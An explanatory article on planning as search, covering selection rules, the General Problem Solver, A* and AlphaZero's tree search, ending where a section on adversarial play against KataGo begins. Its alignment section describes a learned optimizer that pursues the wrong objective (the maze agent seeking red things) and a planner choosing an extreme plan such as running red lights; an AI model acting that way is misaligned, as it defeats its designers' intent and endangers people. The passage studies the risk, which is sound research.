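# Search-Based Models of Planning in Humans and Artificial Agents

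## What it means to describe planning as search

Planning is working out a course of action before carrying it out. Psychologists study it in people and animals, and computer scientists write programs that do it. Both commonly describe it as search, in which the planner considers possible courses of action, evaluates them and picks one. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, calls tree search the dominant framework for modelling how people plan. Theoretical work on AI safety also describes planning as search, and much there depends on exactly what the planner does when it searches.

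### States, actions and the number of plans

Suppose a traveller has to get from home to an airport before check-in closes. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the traveller is, what time it is and how much money is left. An *action*, such as boarding a bus, turns one state into another. The *goal* is a condition that some states satisfy, here being at the desk in time. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to reach the goal, such as walking to the station, taking the train and riding the shuttle to the terminal. A plan can be partial, as when the traveller has decided to take the train but not how to reach the station. The *plan space* is the set of all plans open to the traveller, including poor ones such as taking the bus two stops, walking home and starting again.

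A *decision tree* is a diagram of that space. Home is at the root, with one branch for each action available there. Each branch leads to a new state, which has branches of its own. Every path from the root to a tip is one plan. Searching means following some of these paths in the head, or in a computer's memory, before carrying out a plan.

Nobody follows all of them, because there are too many. With K options at the first step there are K one-step sequences. Each can continue in K ways, which makes K × K after two steps and, after N steps,

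K × K × … × K = K^N.

Four options at each of ten steps give 4^10 = 1,048,576 sequences. A traveller who assessed one per second would need a little over twelve days. Doubling the options to eight gives about 1.07 billion sequences, while doubling the steps to twenty gives about 1.1 trillion, which would take almost 35,000 years at the same pace. A tree reduces the work because plans with the same opening share branches. The ten-step tree has 1,398,100 branches, whereas writing out every plan in full takes more than ten million steps. A planner that notices when two routes lead to the same state can reduce the work further. But even with shared openings, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at roughly 30, so two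 moves by each side allow about 810,000 sequences.

### Candidate set, evaluator and selection rule

"She looked at the routes and took the best one" combines three assumptions about planning. They concern the *candidate set*, which is the plans or parts of plans that the planner considers; the *evaluator*, which scores them; and the *selection rule*, which turns the scores into a choice. The word "search" tends to imply all three, as do some technical definitions. The glossary in Kuperwajs and colleagues' review defines planning as simulating the consequences of potential courses of action and selecting the one that maximises expected value. Read strictly, this definition implies that a person who stops at the first tolerable route is not planning, although the same review covers plenty of work on people who cut their search short.

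In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953), an economist and psychologist, used separate notation for these parts. He wrote A for the set of alternatives open to an organism, identified a subset of A that the organism "considers", and defined a pay-off function V(s) over possible outcomes s. In this report's vocabulary, A is the plan space, the subset is the candidate set and V is the evaluator. The rule for choosing is separate, and Simon listed several. The "economic man" of traditional theory, as Simon described him in the published version of the paper, combines the strongest version of each part: he knows his alternatives, ranks them stably and computes which one ranks highest.

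Any one part can change while the others stay the same. A traveller new to the city may compare routes carefully but leave out the train because they have never heard of it. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon says that an expert chess player seldom considers as many as 100 branches before moving. Which branches are considered depends on *heuristics*, quick estimates or rules for deciding where to search first. Means-ends analysis, a well-known source of candidates, picks an action because it reduces a difference between the present state and the goal. The evaluator can also vary, so a traveller who scores routes by time to spare will rank the same routes differently from one who scores them by fare.

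The chess program that Ruoss and colleagues built shows the parts in a formula. Their neural network takes a position s and a legal move a and predicts the winning chances after that move, written Q̂(s, a). The program then plays

â(s) = argmax over a in A_legal(s) of Q̂(s, a).

*Argmax* means "the option for which this quantity is largest", and *argmin* means the option for which it is smallest. A variant that scores positions from the opponent's side uses argmin to pick the move that leaves the opponent worst off. The program's argmax runs over the thirty or so moves legal now, not over sequences of moves. It therefore maximises exactly, over a complete set, without ever listing a plan. A claim that a system "maximises" is incomplete unless it names the set.

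### Three selection rules, the same three plans

Suppose the traveller considers the bus, then a taxi, then the train, and each option's score is the number of minutes it would leave to spare: 20, 30 and 50 respectively. Under argmax, the traveller takes the train. *Satisficing* means accepting the first option that meets a threshold. With a threshold of 25 minutes, the bus fails and the taxi passes, so the traveller stops without scoring the train. *Sampling* means choosing at random, with better-scored options more likely. In the simplest version, each option's chance is proportional to its score. A common alternative, softmax, gives option i a chance proportional to exp(score_i / T), where T is called the temperature. When T is near zero, softmax behaves like argmax, and when T is high, it approaches a uniformly random choice.

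| Selection rule | Bus (20 min) | Taxi (30 min) | Train (50 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Satisficing, threshold 25, in this order | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling in proportion to score | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Softmax sampling, T = 10 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |
| Softmax sampling, T = 100 | 28.9% | 32.0% | 39.1% |

Unlike argmax, satisficing depends on the order in which options are considered and on where the threshold is set. If the train had come to mind first, the satisficer would have taken it. If the threshold had been 60 minutes, no option would have passed. In his memo, Simon allows two responses to that: lower the threshold or look for more alternatives. He also raises an obvious objection, using the example of a man selling a house. If $15,000 is acceptable, then $16,000 and $25,000 both count as very satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers $25,000. Simon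 replies that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He adds that a chooser who only has to recognise a good outcome needs far less information than one who must rank them all.

Sampling looks harder to defend. In an experiment Simon describes, people guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% O. They tend to guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right on about 58% of guesses (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing X would give 70%. The choice rule can matter as much in machines. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) rated the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, at 2268 Elo when it played its top-scored move and 1367 when it sampled at temperature 1. The two ratings come from separate sets of games, so the gap is only a rough guide.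 Sampling does add variety, however. Ruoss and colleagues switched to it, at a very low temperature, for the first five moves of their online games so that opponents could not exploit a program that repeated itself.

### Procedure and output

The claim that a system examines and compares plans is about its procedure, while the claim that it ends up with the best plan is about its output. Simon calls the corresponding kinds of rationality "procedural" and "substantive". His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. The prices and requirements determine the right answer, regardless of who finds it or how. How to find it is a separate question, and for some problems a best answer exists but no feasible method reaches it.

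Seeing the traveller get into a taxi is not enough to tell how they chose it. They could be the satisficer from the table, a maximiser who has never heard of the train, a sampler on one of the 30% of days when the draw selects the taxi, or someone who takes taxis everywhere without considering any options.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches a space of options for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Many things produce good results without searching, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any algorithm. Its designer did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would work. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, which a record of inputs and outputs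 cannot establish by itself.

Neural networks are harder cases than bottle caps. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, with no explicit search. This means that the program around the network did not search, but the network might still search within its layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the internal activity of Leela's move-choosing network. They took puzzles with a single winning line and replaced the network's activity on one square with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this on the square where the player's *following* move would land, the log odds of the correct immediate move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average drop was only 0.55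 for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the immediate move's landing square and the altered square. A simple classifier could also identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's activity 92% of the time.

This is good evidence of look-ahead in puzzles that the researchers chose because Leela solves them and a weaker network does not. It is weaker evidence of search, because a network can represent one good continuation without comparing several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports signs that the network considers alternative lines, and that it processes information up to seven moves ahead, with large differences between positions.

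A network can also search well and still output the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues identified the move Leela's network would have chosen at each intermediate layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was different. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. In 97.0% of them, the network's estimate of winning chances was higher for the correct move than for the one it played. The researchers attribute these errors to a learned preference for safe moves in the late layers. When they shifted the network's activity against that preference, it recovered the correct move in 71.7% of cases.

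Experimenters can rarely observe people's planning directly, and Kuperwajs and colleagues describe planning as inherently unobservable. The main method of studying it is to fit a computational model to people's choices and see how well it predicts them. A model can predict well and still describe the wrong mechanism. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) demonstrated this in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* with simulations of the two-step task, a standard test for planning. The subject chooses A or B. A usually leads to state *a* and B to state *b*, but on 30% of trials the destinations are swapped, and the state reached may or may not give a reward. Suppose the subject chooses A, reaches *b* on one of the swapped trials, and is rewarded. A planner who knows the layout should now switch to B, which usually leads to *b*, while a subject acting on simple habit repeats A because it was followed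 by a reward. Experimenters therefore interpret the switch as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues then built an agent that never looks ahead. It learns fixed responses to the previous trial, such as choosing A after a reward in *a*. On a simplified version of the task, its choices looked like planning, even under an analysis corrected for a known statistical confound. A planning model would therefore fit this agent's behaviour even though the agent never plans. Success rates may not separate planners from non-planners either. On the original task, a simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simulated habit learner on 55.8%. Planning can also be mistaken for habit. According to some of the work that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, apparent habit may be planning with a wrong idea of the task's layout.

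### Why alignment theorists care how a planner selects

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. Hubinger and colleagues divide it into outer alignment, which means making the training objective match that intention, and inner alignment, which means making any objective that the trained system itself uses to guide its search match the training objective.

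"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates inner alignment failure with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with blue doors and other red objects. If it plans, it may then navigate capably to the wrong place. The paper also raises the concern that a system searching for high scores could take extreme actions far outside what its designers had in mind.

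How extreme the chosen plan is depends on the plan space, the evaluator and the rule for choosing. The traveller's evaluator counts only minutes to spare. If the plan space also includes driving through every red light and arriving with 70 minutes to spare, argmax over the whole space selects that plan. Argmax over just the bus, taxi and train does not, because the plan isn't among the options considered. The satisficer stops at the taxi, and a sampler drawing from the whole space would sometimes pick the red-light plan. The evaluator has the same flaw in every case, but the danger depends on which plans the planner considers and how it chooses among them.

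Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches for options that score high, though not necessarily the highest. Some alignment arguments make the stronger assumption that an agent takes the argmax over all possible options. The alignment researcher Alex Turner, among others, disputes that this is a sensible picture of a capable agent. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

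When someone describes a system as a planner, we can ask which plans it considers, what generates them, what scores them, where the scores are wrong, and what rule it uses to choose a plan from the scores. We can also ask whether the answers come from inspecting the mechanism or only from fitting its behaviour. If an alignment argument relies on the description, we can ask whether its conclusion requires the system to find the highest-scoring of all possible plans, or would still follow if the system compared a handful of plans and chose one that was good enough.

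## The General Problem Solver and means-ends analysis

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, a computer program, in the late 1950s. They published its procedure, so nobody has to infer from its behaviour how it chooses. A typescript of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958) is dated 30 December 1958. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the work in Paris the following June, and the magazine *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed their paper in July.

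Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic using heuristics that came largely from its designers' introspection. For the new program, they asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, then designed it to match the students' comments and written steps as closely as they could. The program was both a work of artificial intelligence and a theory of how people solve problems.

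### Three types of goal

The program works on *objects* and *operators*, which correspond roughly to states and actions. In chess, positions are objects and legal moves are operators. In logic, a formula is an object and a rule for rewriting it is an operator. The program has three types of goal:

- transform object *a* into object *b*;
- reduce a particular difference between *a* and *b*;
- apply operator *q* to object *a*.

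Each type of goal has its own method, and the methods call one another in a procedure known as *means-ends analysis*. To transform *a* into *b*, the program compares the two, finds a difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. If that succeeds, it has a new object *c* and sets up the goal of transforming *c* into *b*. To reduce a difference, it looks for a relevant operator and sets up the goal of applying it. To apply an operator, it checks whether *a* has the form that the operator requires. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming *a* into that form. This is another goal of the first type, so the procedure starts again one level down.

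The program finds relevant operators in a table of connections. For logic, the table has a row for each of six kinds of difference, such as a missing variable or two terms in the wrong order, and a column for each of twelve rewriting rules. A mark in a cell means that the rule affects that difference. The designers also ranked the differences by difficulty, and the program works on the hardest first, even if that creates easier ones.

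Newell, Shaw and Simon called the program general because they kept these methods separate from the subject matter. With a new set of objects, operators and connections, the same methods prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, in a trace of 33 goals. Their everyday example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school, whose reasoning fits in a small table of such connections.

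| Difference | What reduces it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The boy is at home, not at school | Driving there | The car won't start |
| The car needs a new battery | A repair shop | The shop doesn't know he needs one |
| The shop lacks this information | A telephone | |

Each obstacle in the right column becomes the difference in the next row. The father's reasoning starts with the trip and ends with the telephone, which he has to use first.

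### A trace with three discs

The Tower of Hanoi shows the recursion more fully. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, treats it as a classic example of a puzzle that needs no background knowledge. A large, a medium and a small disc sit on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get them all to the right peg, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose we rank the differences by disc size, because larger discs are harder to free. Applying the three goal types by hand then goes like this:

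1. Transform the starting position into the final one. The hardest difference is that the large disc is on the left peg.
2. Reduce that difference. The relevant operator is moving the large disc to the right peg.
3. Apply that operator. It requires a large disc with nothing on top of it and an empty right peg, so the other two discs have to be on the middle peg. Getting them there is a new transform goal.
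4. The hardest difference is now the medium disc. Moving it to the middle peg requires the small disc to be out of the way, on the right peg.
5. Move the small disc to the right peg. Nothing prevents this, so the solver makes the first move.

The solver can now achieve its pending goals in turn. It moves the medium disc to the middle peg, the small disc on top of it, and the large disc to the right peg. It then compares positions again and finds the medium disc in the wrong place, with the small disc on top. It moves the small disc to the left peg, the medium disc to the right peg, and the small disc to the right peg, finishing the puzzle in a total of seven moves, the fewest possible.

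At the start, the small disc could have gone to the middle or the right peg, and both moves look equally good. The solver can choose between them by working back from the large disc. The ranking also helps, because once the large disc is in place, the solver can move the smaller ones without disturbing it.

### The first solution ends the search

In a worked example in *Computers and Automation*, the program has to turn the formula "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It swaps the two halves, rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and swaps P and Q. For the rewriting step, it first tries a different rule from the table. Applying that rule would require removing a difference that is no easier to remove than the original one, so the program rejects the goal and tries the next rule. At goal 16 it compares the current formula with the target, finds them identical and stops.

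The candidates here are operators that might reduce the current difference. The program ranks differences and rejects unpromising goals, but it never scores a complete plan, and it stops at the first one that succeeds. Its selection rule is therefore a form of satisficing, with reaching the goal as the threshold. If a shorter proof exists, the program will not go on to find it. Similarly, the father with the dead battery settles on going to the repair shop without comparing that plan with walking to the school, which might be quicker.

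The program can also produce several outline plans before working out the details. In the published example, it tries the outlines in turn rather than comparing them. The first fails, the second works, and the search ends.

### What a subgoal saves

Take again the planner with four options at each of ten steps, which faces 4^10 sequences, or about a million. Suppose it knows one state that a solution passes through after five steps. It can search for a way to that state and then for a way from there to the goal:

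4^5 + 4^5 = 2 × 1,024 = 2,048.

That is 512 times fewer sequences. In general, splitting N steps into m equal parts, with K options at each step, changes the number of sequences from K^N to m × K^(N/m). Four correct intermediate states, two steps apart, would reduce the ten-step problem to 5 × 4^2 = 80 sequences.

This saving assumes that the planner has the right subgoals. Searching through a halfway state that can't lead to the goal is wasted effort. If the planner has to search fully through each of eight possible halfway states, it examines 16,384 sequences, still far fewer than a million. With 512 possible halfway states, subgoals no longer reduce the search.

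Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that the General Problem Solver's outline plans could cut a problem's difficulty by "whole orders of magnitude". To make an outline, the program drops some details of the problem, which is an early form of what is now called problem relaxation. In logic problems, it ignores the order of the symbols and whether "and", "or" or "if" connects them. It solves the simpler problem with its usual methods, then uses each step of the solution as a subgoal in the full problem. Some outlines cannot be carried out because the missing details mattered. In Newell, Shaw and Simon's example, the outline that works has three steps, while the complete trace has 25 goals. They accepted that time spent on failed outlines counts against the method, but still judged it very powerful.

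### When subgoals interfere

Subgoals also save less search when achieving one undoes another. The standard example is the *Sussman anomaly*, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C sits on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it.

If the planner works on the two parts of the goal separately, it has to undo its own work whichever part it starts with. If it starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it can do that in one move, but this leaves A under both other blocks, so it has to take B off C again to reach A.

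The shortest solution takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first and last moves serve "A on B" and the middle one serves "B on C", so a planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the other cannot produce this sequence. A planner that cannot undo a finished subgoal gets stuck. One that can undo a subgoal and restore it later builds the tower in five moves if it starts with "A on B", or seven if it starts with "B on C". If it stops at its first solution, it keeps this longer plan.

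The problem is partly how the goal is stated. If we add "C on the table" as a third part of the goal and the planner builds from the bottom up, it finds the three-move solution without undoing anything. Ranking the discs by size helped in a similar way in the Tower of Hanoi, but in both cases someone had to supply a good order.

Later planners detected interference automatically. Tate (1975) built INTERPLAN, which uses a summary of the problem's goals, called a "ticklist", to detect and correct interactions. Interference also occurs outside block-stacking. Pollock, in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents*, points out that goals often have several parts, and that a planner normally has to plan for each part and then combine the results. Plans that work separately can interfere with each other when combined, and he regards earlier solutions to this problem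 as only partial.

### Comparing the program with people

To test a program like this as a model of human thinking, researchers record a person thinking aloud and compare the transcript, or *protocol*, with the program's steps. In VanLehn's example, a nine-year-old he calls Cathy had to get three men, Large (200 pounds), Medium (120) and Small (80), across a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Her solution took five crossings: Medium and Small went over, Small came back, Large went over, Medium came back, and Medium and Small went over again.

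VanLehn modelled Cathy's problem solving with means-ends analysis and two heuristics, getting as many men across as possible and getting as much weight across as possible. He matched the model to the transcript almost line by line. After the first crossing, Cathy proposed sending Large next, then said she couldn't, "because someone has to sail the boat back". At that point in the model, the goal of getting Large across has produced the subgoal of returning the boat. A list of her crossings would include the boat's return, but not that she had first wanted to send Large and then noticed that the boat had to come back.

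Protocols also give evidence about the problem a person is trying to solve. A 60-year-old man heard the same instructions and answered at once that two trips would be enough. He had treated the puzzle as arithmetic, dividing 400 pounds of men by 200 pounds a trip. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he suggested ropes. He was searching a different plan space from Cathy's, so fitting a model of her puzzle to his answer would have made him look like a bad planner.

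But the fit between Cathy and the model is weaker evidence than it looks. VanLehn inferred her version of the problem from the same transcript that the model had to match. She never abandoned a line of moves to return to an earlier position, so her case can't show how people recover from failure. She also fell silent several times for three or four seconds, sometimes just before announcing a move, and the goals the model assigns her during those silences can't be checked against her words. The experimenter also prompted her to keep talking, and agreed aloud that somebody had to sail the boat back.

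Other measurements help fill the gaps. According to VanLehn, models in this tradition, including those in Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*, accounted for the time between moves and even for eye movements. Altmann (2002) used response times and errors on the Tower of Hanoi to test a model of how people remember goals. Solving the puzzle depends heavily on setting a goal aside and returning to it later, which taxes human memory much more than a computer's.

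In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues argue that verbal reports can be incomplete or inaccurate. They had people plan routes on a screen where each location hid a gain or a loss, and charged a fee for each location a person clicked to inspect. The clicks recorded what people looked at and in what order. In data from 51 participants, a model that weighs the value of more information against the cost of each click fitted best, ahead of classic search models such as *progressive deepening*, in which a planner follows one line in depth and then returns to the beginning. The differences were modest. On a measure where random clicking scores 0, the best model scored 0.115 and progressive deepening 0.062. The task had no target position to compare with the present one, so it did not test means-ends analysis.

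### When people use it, and when they stop

Water-jug puzzles separate two parts of the method that the Tower of Hanoi runs together. In one well-known version, an 8-litre jug is full, a 5-litre and a 3-litre jug are empty, and the solver has to end with 4 litres in each of the two larger jugs. One simple measure of the remaining difference adds up how far those two jugs are from 4 litres. It starts at 8. Along the shortest solution, which takes seven pours, it then runs

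2, 3, 4, 6, 4, 3, 0.

So the first pour looks like excellent progress, but the next three all increase the difference from the goal. Someone who accepts only moves that reduce this difference is stuck after one pour.

Atwood and Polson (1976), in *A process model for water jug problems*, concluded that a model resembling the General Problem Solver gives a good account of what people do on such puzzles, even though it picks one move at a time without planning sequences of moves or setting subgoals. On these puzzles, people seem to compare their current state with the goal but not to break the problem recursively into subgoals. *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems* (1977) extended the model to four puzzles with the same underlying structure but different stories. The story did not affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how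 many illegal moves they attempted. The extended model, which combines means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and a separate stage that detects illegal moves, accounts for both results.

Means-ends analysis can also interfere with learning. The solutions to some puzzles follow a simple pattern, such as alternating between two operators, and anyone who notices it can solve similar puzzles with little search. In experiments that VanLehn reviews, John Sweller and his colleagues found that people rarely discover such patterns while using means-ends analysis. More people found the pattern when the researchers changed the task in ways that discouraged the strategy. A plausible explanation is that people using means-ends analysis attend to the gap between the present state and the goal, and so overlook the pattern in the moves they have already made.

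The General Problem Solver had a similar limitation. Its designers listed learning rules such as "reduce everything to sines and cosines" among the work still to do. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, treats means-ends problem solving as a general description of human cognition, but thinks the theory has to include how strongly a person has learned each rule. He argues that it otherwise can't explain why people vary or why they improve with practice.

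With enough practice, people may stop searching on familiar problems. In one study that VanLehn describes, Hinsley, Hayes and Simon read algebra problems slowly to people who already knew the subject. More than half had decided what type of problem it was before hearing a fifth of the text. After hearing only "A river steamer", one of them predicted "one of those river things", with journeys upstream and downstream to compare. VanLehn writes that experts do not seem to search at all on routine problems. They recognise the type of problem, recall a procedure and carry it out.

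## A* and AlphaZero: search guided by an evaluation

The General Problem Solver stops at the first plan that works, even if another has a lower cost. A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, keeps searching until it finds the plan with the lowest cost. It works on any problem where each action has a known cost and a plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, such as finding a route on a map. A* and AlphaZero, a much later program that plays chess and Go, both use an estimate of how good a state is to decide where to search next. They differ in what happens when the estimate is wrong.

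### How A* works

For every state n that it has reached, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

g(n) is the lowest cost of any route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of a complete plan that passes through n. A* keeps a list, the *frontier*, of states it has reached but not yet expanded. At each step it takes the state with the lowest f off the frontier and *expands* it, which means adding the states reachable from it in one action. It stops when the state with the lowest f is the goal.

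Suppose the traveller decides to drive to the airport by the shortest route. Three roads leave home, running 7 km to town A, 7 km to town B and 6 km to town C. From A, a 12 km road winds round a lake to the airport. From B, a road runs 6 km to town D and then another 5 km to the airport. Other roads lead from C into the hills. The straight-line distance to the airport is 10 km from home, 5 km from A, 10 km from B, 13 km from C and 5 km from D.

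These straight-line distances can serve as h. Each is the shortest route's length in an easier problem, in which the traveller may drive across fields and water. The General Problem Solver also relaxes problems, but it follows the steps of the easier solution, whereas A* uses only that solution's length.

| A* expands | Frontier afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|
| Home | A: 7 + 5 = 12; B: 7 + 10 = 17; C: 6 + 13 = 19 |
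| A | B: 17; C: 19; airport via A: 19 + 0 = 19 |
| B | D: 13 + 5 = 18; C: 19; airport via A: 19 |
| D | Airport via D: 18 + 0 = 18; C: 19 |

The airport now has the lowest f, so A* returns the 18 km route through B and D. The search had already found a complete route after two expansions, and a satisficer willing to drive 19 km would have stopped there. A* continued because the route through B might have been as short as 17 km.

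### Why the route is the shortest

A heuristic is *admissible* if it never overestimates the remaining cost, meaning that h(n) ≤ h*(n) for every n, where h*(n) is the lowest cost of any route from n to the goal. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter than a straight line. More generally, relaxing a problem gives an admissible heuristic because every plan allowed in the full problem is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the lowest-cost plan in the relaxed problem cannot cost more.

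To prove that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a shortest route, call the length of that route L, and suppose A* is about to stop with a longer one. Follow a shortest route from home to the first place that A* has not yet expanded at its lowest possible cost, and call this place n. A* has expanded the place just before n at its lowest cost, so n is on the frontier with the correct g. Because h never overestimates,

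f(n) = g(n) + h(n) ≤ g(n) + h*(n) = L.

At the goal, h is zero, so f is the length of the route A* is about to return, which is more than L. But A* always takes the place with the lowest f, so it would have taken n before the goal. This is a contradiction, so A* cannot return a longer route. The proof assumes that A* returns a place to the frontier whenever it finds a shorter route to it.

A* is no longer guaranteed to find the shortest route if h overestimates the remaining distance. If the estimate for D were 7 km instead of 5, its f would be 20, and A* would return the 19 km route round the lake. Programmers sometimes overestimate on purpose to save time. Multiplying every h in the example by 1.5 makes A* stop after expanding only home and A. It returns the 19 km route, and with this multiplier the result is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest route. If h is zero everywhere,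 A* still finds the shortest route, but it has no estimates to guide it and would expand C and every other place less than 18 km from home before stopping.

### Maximising without listing every plan

There are infinitely many routes to the airport in this example, because the traveller could drive back and forth between home and A any number of times before going on. A* found the one with the smallest total by expanding four places, and it never looked beyond C. If the roads past C led through ten junctions with four choices at each, they would add over a million routes, and A* would rule them all out with a single sum, 6 + 13 = 19.

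A planner can therefore maximise over all plans without enumerating them. Anyone who argues that a real agent cannot be a maximiser because there are too many plans to check must also explain why the agent cannot rule out plans without examining them. There is often a good explanation, since A* is guaranteed to find the best plan only if it has exact costs for every action and an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. Even then, the frontier can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, until the computer runs out of memory.

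A* also tolerates some very bad estimates. The straight-line distance from A is 5 km and the real distance is 12 km, but this error caused only one unnecessary expansion. The heuristic affects which routes A* explores, but A* ranks finished routes by their real length.

### How AlphaZero searches

Chess and Go programs rarely have that safeguard. They stop examining most lines of play long before the end of the game, so they have to choose moves using estimates. Programmers could write reasonable rules for estimating who was ahead in chess. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to do this for Go, and programs had to learn their evaluations from recorded games or by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learns by self-play and uses one design for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

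AlphaZero has a neural network with two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, which serves as a first guess at how good the move is. The *value* estimates the player's chances of winning from the position. The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that, in the definition of Kuperwajs and colleagues, averages the results of many simulated continuations. Each simulation has three steps:

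1. Starting from the current position, follow moves through the tree until reaching a position that is not yet in it.
2. Add that position and have the network evaluate it.
3. Include the new value in the average for every move along the path, and add one to each move's visit count.

At each position x on the way down, the program follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(x, a) + c · π(a | x) · √N / (1 + n(x, a)).

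Q(x, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, π(a | x) is the policy's probability for it, n(x, a) is its visit count, N is the total number of visits to all moves from x, and c is a constant. Q favours moves that have turned out well, and the other term adds a bonus for moves with high probability under the policy and few visits.

Suppose that c is 1 and that 16 simulations have given three moves these figures:

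| Move | Average value Q | Policy probability | Visits | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72 |
| Y | 0.55 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |

The next simulation follows Y. For an untried move, the bonus is c · π · √N, so a move with a tenth of the policy probability needs a hundred times as many simulations to get the same bonus. This makes the search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional engine it played.

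When the simulations run out, the program chooses its move by visit count, not by average value. The probability of choosing a move is proportional to n^(1/τ), where n is the move's visit count and τ works like the temperature in softmax. A high average over three simulations may be due to chance, whereas a move only collects thousands of visits if its average stays high or the policy strongly favours it.

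During training, the visit counts are also the target for the policy, so the network learns to predict which move the search would choose. The value output learns to predict who wins the self-play games.

### A choice pulled towards the policy

The designers of AlphaZero arrived at the formula for following moves by hand. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what it approximately optimises. Let y be any way of dividing probability among the legal moves, and let q(a) be the search's current average value for move a. The shares of visits come close to the y that maximises

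Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π, y).

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL(π, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / y(a)), which is zero when y equals the policy and grows as y moves away from it. The choice is therefore *regularised*: it gains from high values and pays a penalty for departing from the network's first guess. The weight of the penalty, with |A| legal moves, is

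λ = c · √N / (|A| + N),

which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the search goes on.

An example with two moves shows how this differs from a plain argmax. The policy gives the first move a probability of 90% and the second 10%, but the search estimates their values at 0.50 and 0.60. If those values stay fixed and c is 1, the maximising shares are as follows.

| Simulations | First move (policy's favourite) | Second move (higher value) |
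|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |
| Plain argmax of value | 0% | 100% |

After 100 simulations, a program that plays the most visited move would play the first, although the search estimates a higher value for the second. The regularised choice maximises value minus a penalty. The penalty shrinks with more simulations, so the choice approaches the one that maximises value alone.

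Visit counts lag behind the exact solution. When a simulation finds a strong continuation, the averages change at once, but the counts take many more simulations to catch up. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that computes the exact solution instead of relying on counts. It reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations. This result supports their account of the search. It also suggests that the pull towards the policy was not what limited the original's performance, since the improved version keeps that pull.

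More simulations bring the choice closer to the move with the highest q, the search's own estimate of a move's value. That move can still be bad if the estimates are wrong, and some experiments on Go show that they can be badly wrong.

### An adversary for a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures an opposing group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, uses a search like AlphaZero's. With more than about 128 simulations, or *visits*, per move, it plays better than any human.

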